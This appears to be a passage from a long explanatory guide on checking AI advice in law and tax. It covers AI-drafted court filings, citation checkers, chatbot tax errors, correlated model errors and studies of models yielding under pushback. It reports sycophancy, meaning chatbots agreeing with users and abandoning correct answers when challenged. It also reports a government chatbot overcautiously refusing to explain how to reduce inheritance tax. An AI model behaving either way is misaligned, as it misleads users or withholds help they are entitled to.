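Federal courts hear only a small part of American litigation. Evictions, debts and family disputes mostly go to state courts. A Stanford team examined complaints from four of these courts, and Stanford HAI published the results in *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* in November 2026.

The team found that ordinary AI detectors work badly on legal writing, which uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. To calibrate the detectors, the researchers used documents from Charlotin's database that an AI had certainly helped to write. They then estimated how many recent complaints were more like those documents than like filings from before ChatGPT.

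By that measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that San Francisco's share is also over a third and both figures exclude debt collection cases. Among people without lawyers in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

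The researchers call their method conservative, since it can miss a chatbot's draft that someone has rewritten carefully enough to look like the older filings. Results from a single detector varied widely, which is a reason to distrust any exact percentage, including the 18% in federal courts. The upward trend is more reliable because both studies found it, using different methods in different courts.

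### Whether AI-drafted cases fail more often

Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among those that finished within 180 days of filing, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami reached a gloomier conclusion in a June 2026 paper, which Law360 Pulse describes. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that showed signs of AI with complaints that didn't:

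| | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39% |
| Plaintiff won | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after chatbots arrived, which dilutes any effect on the cases that used AI. If a fifth of the complaints are AI-drafted and courts dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.5 points. Shah and Levy's figures are consistent with an increase of that size.

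Neither comparison shows that using AI makes a given case more likely to fail. Cohen-Sasson's explanation is that people now file weaker cases. The work of drafting a complaint used to deter some people, and a lawyer might have told others that they had no case. A chatbot removes the work and tends to agree with its user. If that is right, many of the extra dismissals are of cases that people would not have filed before, and those who filed them have lost some months of their time and a filing fee, which is $405 in federal court.

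But using a chatbot badly can also ruin a good case. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thinks she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

### Access to the courts, and who does the checking

Some people could not have brought a case without AI. Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI in 2025, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Zhong has no legal training, but he uses AI to contest the work of professionals in the full sense. He checks the other side's filings for improper citations and gaps in logic,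 and when the universities' lawyers threatened to seek their fees from him, he used AI to work out a reply.

Shah and Levy's figures suggest that Zhong isn't the only person without a lawyer to have had some success. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days of filing rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by mid-2025. Some of those settlements may have been worth very little, but a person who never files gets nothing. Over the same period, early dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for every extra settlement.

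Judges and opponents had to read all of these cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of cases also grew, so total entries per court were up 158%. Federal courts can't add judges to keep up, because only Congress can create the posts.

Length is part of the problem. In September 2026, a judge of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals in Great Britain, warned about a 132,000-word argument produced with ChatGPT. Reading it once at 250 words a minute would take almost nine hours, without looking up any cases. Judge Patrick Schiltz of the federal court in Minnesota told a self-represented litigant that they "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. A short argument is also safer for someone without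 a lawyer because it contains fewer claims to check.

Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden. Cases with lawyers have also become busier, rising from 18.2 to 22.5 docket entries in the first 180 days, and companies that file debt claims in bulk can use the same AI tools. It is fair to say that laypeople aren't solely to blame, but much of the extra work still falls on their opponents. If a self-represented plaintiff cites ten cases that don't exist, the other side's lawyer has to search for all ten, and the client pays for the time.

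AI can therefore open the courts to more people while shifting the checking onto others. How much checking is left to others depends largely on whether people do the first two checks before they file. Some courts now require this. UNC Law Library describes an amendment to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". That covers the first check and at least part of the second.

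### What automatic citation checkers catch

Software can do much of the looking up. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, tested AI models on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs, into which they had inserted five kinds of error. These are the shares that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught when it could search legal databases and the web:

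| Error | Caught | Check it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | Does it exist? |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% | Does it exist? |
| The quotation doesn't match the text | 82.6% | Does it say that? |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 84.0% | Does it say that? |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | Does it say that? |

The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbering. The checker also found more than ten genuine typing errors in citations and quotations that the lawyers who wrote the briefs had missed. But these percentages measure only the share of errors caught, so a checker that flagged every citation would score 100% on all five. A user also needs to know how often the checker flags a correct citation.

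The claim that Haines excuses late filings is the kind of error in the fourth row, which the checker missed about one time in six. The checker also might not flag that a California court doesn't follow Haines, because none of the five categories covers law that is out of date or from the wrong place. The categories also don't cover a correct rule that doesn't fit the facts. So even when the checker finds no errors, the litigant still has to do the third and fourth checks.

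People without lawyers can get some of this help free. Charlotin's checker, Pelaikan, was free for three documents a month in June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). It is worth using even on a short document. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong in this way. If errors occur at random, a draft with 20 citations from that model has about a 74% chance of containing at least one. Newer models may do better, but even one invented case can get a person into trouble.

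A case missing from CourtListener may still exist, because many American opinions are available only through expensive services such as Westlaw and Lexis. A librarian at a public law library can often find out whether it does, and until then it is safer to leave the case out. Canadians can check cases more easily because CanLII, a free database, holds most of their country's court opinions. Liu and colleagues argue that American courts should also make their opinions free to read, and should tell people without lawyers how to verify citations.

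Courts could use such tools on everyone's papers, including companies'. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents made up to 62% fewer errors and worked up to 34% faster on the requirements that involved the most searching. Until courts routinely use such help, a person who doesn't answer a claim can't count on the judge to find the mistakes in it.

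## Checking tax advice: rules, sums and personal facts

Tax rules are law, so a layperson can check them against their sources in the same way as other legal rules. But tax advice usually ends in a number, and the number can be wrong for three reasons. The chatbot may have the rule wrong, for example by using last year's limit. It may make an arithmetic mistake. Or it may apply a correct rule to someone the rule doesn't cover.

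These mistakes need different checks. Tax authorities publish the rules, and a taxpayer can redo the arithmetic with a calculator or tax software. Whether a rule covers her depends on facts that only she has and on legal definitions she may never have read.

### One return with three mistakes

Suppose the employee who works from home is single, earns $60,000 in 2026 and gives $600 in cash to a food bank. Her rent is $22,000 a year, and the room she works in takes up 15% of her flat. She asks a chatbot to estimate her federal income tax:

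| | Correct | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Standard deduction | −$16,100 | −$16,100 |
| Donation | −$600 | $0 |
| Home office | $0 | −$3,300 |
| Taxable income | $43,300 | $40,600 |
| 10% of the first $12,400 | $1,240 | $1,240 |
| 12% of the rest | $3,708 | $3,834 |
| Tax | $4,948 | $5,074 |

The chatbot left out the donation, which is a mistake about the rule. Most people subtract a fixed amount, the standard deduction, instead of listing their deductions one by one (itemising). From 2022 to 2025, people who took the standard deduction could not deduct donations. Now a single person who takes it can also deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts. The mistake costs the employee $72. She could find the new rule on the IRS website, but nothing in the chatbot's answer would prompt her to look. Up-to-date tax software would include a question about donations.

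The arithmetic mistake is in the second-to-last row. Twelve per cent of $28,200 is $3,384, but the chatbot swapped two digits, which added $450. Anyone with a calculator can catch this if the chatbot shows its working.

The home office deduction is a mistake of application, and it takes $396 off her tax. A calculator won't reveal the mistake, because the subtraction is correct. Under IRS guidance, employees can't take the deduction, and tax software normally offers it only to people who report business income. But if she believes she is self-employed because of the chatbot's answer, she may enter that in the software, which will accept it. According to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025), the US Tax Court has held that TurboTax, a popular tax program, is only as good as the information entered.

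The three mistakes partly cancel out, so the chatbot's total is only $126 too high. If she corrects only the swapped digits, her tax falls to $4,624, which is $324 too low. Comparing the answer with tax software line by line is therefore safer than checking whether the total looks about right. She should enter her facts into the software, not the chatbot's conclusions about them.

### How chatbots did with individual questions

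A test by the personal finance site NerdWallet shows where current chatbots go wrong. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock describes how three staff members each put seven questions to the default versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, producing 63 transcripts. Three questions came from an IRS practice quiz for enrolled agents, who are federally licensed tax advisers. The other four were open-ended, and for each the testers played an invented filer who gave some facts only if the chatbot asked.

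The chatbots got nearly all the quiz questions right. They did worse with the invented filers, making mistakes about both tax rules and personal facts. One answer had the standard deduction wrong by nearly $3,000, and another included a discontinued tax credit for a new electric car. Several answers named the wrong state to file in. In one case, the chatbot had confused the state where a student went to college with the state where the student had a summer job.

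A filer would notice being sent to the wrong state, but could easily miss an outdated standard deduction because it looks like any other number. Woock thinks the invented filers would probably have been fine, because tax software or an accountant would have caught most of the errors before filing. NerdWallet gave no overall error rate, and results vary a lot with the question. Shibu mentions a Loyola University Chicago study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two thirds of the time.

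In The Finance Buff's *AI Tax Calculator*, personal finance blogger Harry Sit tested four free chatbots on the new donation rule. Sit invented an unmarried 63-year-old with Social Security, investment income and a $1,500 cash donation, whose correct 2026 tax was $1,640, and told the chatbots to use only official IRS figures for 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20 all answered $1,910, and ChatGPT 5.4 answered $325.

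The three that agreed had all left out the donation. A filer who took their agreement as proof would have overpaid by $270. She would also have had trouble finding the mistake with a pocket calculator. Multiplying the $1,000 deduction by 12%, the top rate on her ordinary income, gives only $120 of the saving. The other $150 comes from the deduction moving $1,000 of her investment gains from a 15% rate to 0%.

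Sit then told the chatbots, "I heard that cash donations are deductible" for people who take the standard deduction. Claude then gave the correct figure of $1,640, as did ChatGPT, which Sit had also asked to recheck its Social Security figure. Gemini and Grok overcorrected to $1,411 because they subtracted the donation too early in the calculation, a mistake many human tax writers also make. A vague objection was enough to fix two of the four answers, but only someone who had heard of the new rule could have raised it. A filer who hasn't could ask which relevant rules have changed in the past two years, although Sit didn't test that.

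### Full tax returns

A full return is harder to get right than a single question because a mistake on one form carries over to the next. The New York Times tested Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on eight fictional filers from the training materials of TaxSlayer, a tax software company. The chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article. They did better when the reporters used the most advanced models and sorted every piece of information by the IRS form it belonged to, but that sorting is much of the work that requires tax knowledge.

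The article doesn't say which versions the reporters used, and an average doesn't show whether a few errors were huge and most were small. Benchmarks (standard sets of test cases for comparing models) are more informative. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple returns and supplied every necessary fact. The best models calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly.

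Models have since become much better. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, scores nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, on returns for 55 invented filers for the 2025 tax year. The models get IRS guidance, an empty return and some of the facts. They have to ask a simulated taxpayer for the rest, and the taxpayer answers only the exact question asked. Claude Opus 5.5 got every important entry right on 64.0% of returns, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right most often, on 81.8% of returns.

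No model completed more than 64.0% of returns perfectly, so Fable 5.1 must have reached the right result with at least one wrong entry on more than one return in six. As with the employee's estimate, the total can be correct even when an entry above it is wrong, and that entry can still affect a state return or the following year's tax. The 55 cases together cover 63 tax issues, so most are probably more complicated than an ordinary employee's return.

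Chatbots now have bigger weaknesses in tax than arithmetic. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* tested 18 models on US tax research questions, mostly about corporate tax. The best score for calculations was 88%, compared with 73% for forms and filings and 71% for disputes and precedents. The best model gave a complete answer to only 49% of the questions, and the typical answer was mostly right but left out something necessary. Corporate tax questions are very different from home-office ones, but the pattern fits Sit's test, where the chatbots followed the right steps but missed a deduction. Such omissions are hard for a layperson to notice.

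### Official chatbots

The UK government launched its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in its official app in May 2026. It answers from about 80,000 pages of public guidance. ICAEW's *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) notes that it does not use the more detailed manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. In the government's own testing, 90% of the chatbot's answers across all topics were accurate.

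The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who can't afford tax advice, tried it that month with common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers. The chatbot correctly told someone with £5,000 of bank interest that the interest alone didn't require a tax return. It wrongly said that a person who gives a house to their sister owes no capital gains tax. And it told someone with a £33,000 pension that they didn't have to repay their winter fuel payment, which is true only if their total taxable income, not just the pension, is £35,000 or less.

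Acting on the answer about the house could be very expensive. The law treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the giver bought the house for £150,000, never lived in it and gives it away when it is worth £250,000, the gain is £100,000, even though no money has changed hands. After the £3,000 exemption, the tax at 24% is £23,280.

The chatbot misapplied the rule in its answer about the pension. The user could have caught the mistake by reading to the end, where the chatbot said to check total income and linked to the guidance, but the answer began with a confident no. Asking for short answers may make this worse. Researchers at the Open Data Institute (ODI) found that chatbots answering questions about UK government services became less accurate when told to be concise.

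LITRG found GOV.UK Chat less accurate on tax than the official accuracy figure of 90%, but its sample was small and it gave no figure of its own. In July, LITRG advised accountants in Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) to remind clients to verify what the chatbot tells them. The consumer group Which? found the chatbot overcautious about inheritance tax, as it repeatedly refused to say how to reduce it. Which? also found that its answer about rental income was correct but incomplete, because it didn't mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

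The IRS chatbot that handles unpaid tax fails in a more obvious way than the British chatbot, whose answer about the house reads like a correct one. The IRS chatbot picks from replies that people wrote in advance and doesn't use generative AI. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's tax inspector, found that 29 of the 206 paths through its menus needed improvement, some because they led to broken links. The auditors also typed in 53 search terms. For 44 of them, the chatbot either didn't recognise the term or gave an inadequate reply, which was sometimes a piece of computer code.

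The IRS had never assessed how accurate its chatbot was. When users reported whether an answer had helped, the chatbot displayed the message, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." But IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. Users therefore couldn't usefully contest a wrong answer this way, because their objections couldn't change anything. The IRS says it has since fixed the broken links and the inadequate replies.

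### Whether laypeople spot tax errors

No published experiment seems to have shown ordinary filers a mix of right and wrong AI tax answers and counted how many of the wrong ones they caught. The people who found the errors described above either knew tax well or had the right answers in front of them. Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that AI's tax mistakes are often hard for non-experts to spot because they are legal or factual errors hidden inside the numbers. That is plausible, but it is an opinion. The experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues on financial decisions is fairly close to the subject, but the AI in it always gave sound advice.

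Some findings from medicine and law probably apply to tax. People who judged medical answers by reading them were poor at telling accurate from inaccurate ones, and there is no obvious reason they would do better with advice about deductions. Missing facts are a problem in tax too, as NerdWallet's filers showed.

The results of checking are less likely to carry over to tax. A patient who doubts a diagnosis usually can't produce a better one at home, but a filer who doubts a tax figure can enter her wages and donations into software and get the right figure without knowing why the chatbot's was wrong. Laypeople who do this should catch far more errors in rules and arithmetic than anyone who only reads the advice. The software won't help them catch errors in how the rules apply to their own facts, because it can't tell whether a room is used only for business or whether a child lived with a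 parent for more than half the year. The chat window inside a tax program also needs checking, because its answers don't necessarily come from the part that does the calculations. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* cites an older Washington Post test in which the chatbots of two leading tax software companies gave wrong or irrelevant first answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions.

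### Why errors surface late or never

Which errors the tax authority finds depends on what information it has. The IRS recalculates the tax on each return, so it would probably find the employee's swapped digits within months if she copied them onto a paper form. It also compares returns with reports from employers and banks, and may write to a taxpayer about missing income a year or more after filing. It has no record of her $600 donation, so it will not tell her that she could have deducted it. It usually finds an improper deduction only if it audits the return.

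A bigger refund therefore doesn't show that the advice was good. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* quotes an X user who said Grok had helped raise a refund by $1,400. Grok may have found a deduction the filer had missed, but the IRS often pays a refund first and questions it later, so the money could have arrived even if the advice was wrong. If the employee claims her home office for three years before the IRS objects, she will owe $1,188 in tax, plus interest and possibly a penalty of about $238.

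In the UK, HMRC normally has four years after the end of the tax year to claim more tax, six if the taxpayer was careless and 20 if the error was deliberate. People who have overpaid generally have four years to claim the money back, but they have to find the mistake themselves.

Tax planning errors can be the worst, because correcting the return doesn't undo what the person did. A NerdWallet writer asked a chatbot what people could do between New Year and the filing deadline to reduce their taxable income. One of its suggestions was to sell investments at a loss. Losses count only for the year of the sale, so anyone who followed the advice in February would have sold the investments and got no deduction on the return they were preparing.

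### Who pays for the mistake

The taxpayer owes the correct tax whatever the chatbot said, and nearly always interest too. Only the penalty is open to argument.

In the United States, the penalty for negligence is 20% of the underpaid tax, but Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* explains that it doesn't apply if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Wood LLP's *IRS Waives* calls reliance on a professional a classic way to show this. Courts require that the adviser was competent, that the taxpayer supplied all the necessary facts, and that the taxpayer honestly relied on the advice. A chatbot will probably fail the first condition because it isn't a professional, and it often lacks necessary facts.

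Blaming software hasn't worked well either. Gray Reed reports that several taxpayers have tried it to escape penalties and failed. *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, says the Tax Court's August 2026 decision in Beacom v. Commissioner again showed how little protection retail software gives. But IRS regulations also excuse an honest misunderstanding of the law and an isolated slip in arithmetic or copying. The employee might have a fair case if she could show that she tried to check the rule and misread it.

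In the UK, ICAEW's *Suspension of penalties for a one-off tax error* (2026) explains that the penalty is a percentage of the tax at stake, and that the percentage depends on how the error came about and how HMRC learned of it. Someone who took reasonable care pays no penalty. A careless taxpayer pays between 15% and 30% if HMRC contacts them first. At those rates, the person who gave away the house would owe roughly £3,500 to £7,000 on top of the tax if they left the gain off a return.

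Whether a taxpayer was careless depends on their situation, and not hiring an accountant isn't automatically careless. In Krason v HMRC (2026), discussed in Tax Journal's *Krason careless conduct*, a tribunal rejected the argument that a reasonable person would have obtained written advice, and found that the taxpayer hadn't been careless. Following bad advice isn't always an excuse, though. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* describes two pension scheme administrators who ignored HMRC's notices on the consistent advice of a firm of advisers. The Upper Tribunal agreed that they had no reasonable excuse, although it set aside the lower tribunal's handling of the size of the penalties.

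No court in either country seems to have decided whether relying on a chatbot's advice excuses an error in a return. The AI cases so far mostly concern what people later said in court. Cattell's *AI at the tax tribunal* describes how Felicity Harber appealed against a capital gains tax penalty and cited nine tribunal decisions that did not exist. But Tax Journal reports that another taxpayer who had used AI won a case about the child benefit charge in January 2026.

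Official chatbots may offer taxpayers little extra protection. Which? explains that HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice, but only if the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and collecting the tax anyway would be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power. HMRC looks at whether the advice was clear and unconditional. GOV.UK Chat's answers come with repeated reminders to check the official guidance, so they will rarely meet that test. US law cancels a penalty that results from an IRS employee's wrong written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate facts. It is doubtful that an automated reply counts as such advice.

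A person who checked the answer still has a better case than one who didn't, if they can prove they checked. GOV.UK Chat saves conversations for only 90 days, while HMRC may not ask about a return for years. LITRG recommends taking screenshots of the chatbot's answers. It makes sense to save a dated copy of the official page too, as evidence that the taxpayer tried to get the rule right.

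## Getting a second opinion from another AI or a professional

The employee can check her deduction against tax software, but no website can tell the man whether he is bleeding, and the tenant may not know how local judges treat a late answer. Where there is nothing to look up, or the person can't follow what they find, they can put the question to someone or something else. There are four main choices:

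| Second source | Usual cost | Usual time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, in a new conversation | Free | A minute | An answer that changes by chance or with the wording |
| A different model | Free for basic versions | A few minutes | Errors peculiar to the first model |
| A tool that reviews answers, such as a citation checker | Free to a few tens of dollars | Minutes | The kinds of error it looks for |
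| A professional | Free from some public services and charities, otherwise often hundreds of dollars | An hour to several weeks | Missing facts, misapplied rules and anything that takes an examination |

Free professional help is easy to overlook. Many health services and insurers run nurse phone lines, legal aid groups hold eviction clinics, and IRS-trained volunteers prepare tax returns for people with modest incomes, probably including the employee.

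A second AI is faster to consult than a professional, but it also relies on the user's description of the problem. Two chatbots may agree only because the user left the same fact out of both descriptions.

### Why independence matters

Even with all the facts, a second opinion helps only if its errors fall on different questions from those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that can give the share of questions two models both get wrong:

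both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if knowing whether one model is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is. For models with equal error rates, ρ is 1 if they always fail together.

Suppose two models each get 15% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Over 10,000 questions, the formula gives:

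| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7,225 | 7,990 |
| They disagree | 2,550 | 1,020 |
| Both wrong | 225 | 990 |

The first model makes 1,500 errors, an error rate of 15%. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model disagrees with 1,275 of them (85%), and only 3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second model disagrees with just 510 (34%), and 11% of the agreed answers are wrong. In that case, agreement reduces the user's risk of a wrong answer only slightly, from 15% to 11%.

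A disagreement is more informative. In both columns, it raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 15% to 50%. That is a good reason to look further, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

### How often models make the same mistake

Asking the same model again is the least independent option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to hard multiple-choice science questions, with 50 attempts at each. On 77% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least four times in five, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so consistent answers were only slightly more likely to be right.

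GPT-4.1 is an old model, and consistency was a better sign of accuracy for a smaller model that had to reason step by step, though 28% of its consistent answers were still wrong, compared with 42% of all its answers. But in a user study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), some participants who saw ten similar answers from one model took the similarity as a sign of accuracy.

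Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

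The pattern is at least as strong in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, some of them on tax. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority's answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the models were weak, and none could search the web. A user who asks three leading chatbots with web access should do better, but two of them can still agree on a wrong answer when the third is right.

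Estimates of the correlation vary with the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those levels, the second model in the example would flag about half of the first one's errors. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations between about 0.38 and 0.65 for most pairs. Shared errors also appeared in Harry Sit's tax test, where three of four chatbots gave the same wrong total because they all missed the new donation rule.

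*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But a surprising event can make forecasts wrong together even when the models share no fault. Questions about existing law or tax rules don't depend on future events, so 0.6 is probably nearer the top of the range for them than the middle.

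Consulting more AI models does not catch every error. In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. On hard science questions that the models had to answer in their own words, as chatbots normally do, every model Chen tested failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

### Another company or a better model

Switching to a model from another company is common advice, and it helps a little. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to infer which claims each model judged true, in a set of true and false claims. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method of reading the internal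 activity, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The formula shows why the second model's accuracy tends to matter more than a low correlation. If two models are each wrong 15% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, the second flags 54% of the first one's errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 raises that share to 63%. With the correlation still at 0.36, a second model that is wrong only 5% of the time flags 76%. So someone who has used a free chatbot may gain more from the best model they can get, even one from the same company, than from another free one. If the second model is clearly better, its answer is also the one to prefer when the two disagree.

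### What people do with two opinions

Even an accurate second opinion may not improve a person's decision. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They received advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw a second opinion.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions came from other laypeople. Participants followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. In the second experiment, with 516 people, whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI made no difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

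Some of these second opinions were poor. One set agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews, and since the AI was right on 75%, at most 55% of the opinions in that set can have been right. But even advisers who usually agreed with the AI did not help. Disagreement made participants rely less on the AI whether or not it was right, and they had no good way to tell whether it was.

Asking for a second opinion only when in doubt may work better. In the third experiment, 336 people judged the reviews, and those with access to a second opinion had to request it. Participants who requested it at least once followed wrong advice less often and did not reject correct advice more often, but only when the second source usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

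Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked participants to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed daters would want to meet again, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three models than with one on income (73.7% correct versus 70.6%) and dating (medians of 68% and 64%), but not on reoffending. They were no more accurate with five models than with one on any task.

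Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, which shows how they treated a majority that contradicted them. These are the results for income with three advisers:

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Person kept their own right answer | 21% | 60% |
| Person kept their own wrong answer | 10% | 54% |

A single dissenter made people much more willing to stand by their initial judgment, and the increase was at least as large when that judgment was wrong as when it was right. When a panel of five split three to two, its advice did not significantly improve results on any task. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them.

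People who can't judge either of two answers may do no better than someone who accepts the first. Xu and colleagues showed laypeople an AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least certain about. The laypeople got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone.

When two answers conflict, it is useful to find out what the disagreement is about. If one chatbot tells a tenant that she has three days to leave and another says that only a court can remove her, she can ask each which rule it relies on and look that rule up. If the chatbots assumed different states, she can settle the matter herself. If she can't settle it, the consequences of each possible mistake are a better guide than which answer sounds more convincing. She would lose an afternoon by preparing a defence she doesn't need, but she could lose her flat by moving out unnecessarily.

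### Asking "are you sure?"

Many people seek a second opinion by challenging the first answer in the same conversation. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) tested this on four small open models. After each multiple-choice answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without giving a reason. When the models had room for a full reply, they abandoned 4% to 20% of their right answers and corrected 34% to 50% of their wrong ones.

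Whether challenging a model's answer helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If the model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, a challenge improves accuracy only when the model's starting accuracy is below c / (c + k). The model Qwen3-8B corrected 43.1% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.6% of its right ones, so its break-even point was 77%. It started at 70.5% and gained about four points. A chatbot with the same rates that was right 90% of the time would abandon 113 right answers and correct 43 wrong ones in every 1,000 answers.

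Stronger models may back down less when challenged. But *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, challenges that gave no reason made models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. Reasoning problems probably differ because a model can work through them again, whereas doubting an answer doesn't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a filing deadline.

Models face a harder test when the user asserts a particular wrong answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. When a user contradicted a correct answer with a false claim, the models abandoned the correct answer 7.0% of the time, from 0.4% for the most resistant model to 14.1% for the least. They did so 9.0% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson. The models were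 less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user cited invented studies than when the user merely asserted the claim, perhaps because the citations gave them something to examine.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tracked conversations in which patients disputed a diagnosis three times. Most of the changes Claude Sonnet 5 made to its leading diagnosis (70.5%) came after the first objection.

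If models backed down mainly when they were wrong, backing down would be a useful sign that the original answer was mistaken. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found some tendency to do this, but the models also abandoned some right answers. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether models that had resisted one wrong suggestion about a medical question would accept a right one. GPT-5.2 came closest to accepting right suggestions and refusing wrong ones. Most of the others accepted both at nearly the same rate.

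Users can therefore infer little about the first answer's accuracy from whether the AI apologizes and changes it or stands by it. They learn more from a reason they can check. Reading the whole reply also helps, because a correction can be easy to miss. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that models often mix a correction with hedging and agreement, so users may keep their mistaken belief.

### Second-opinion tools and trials

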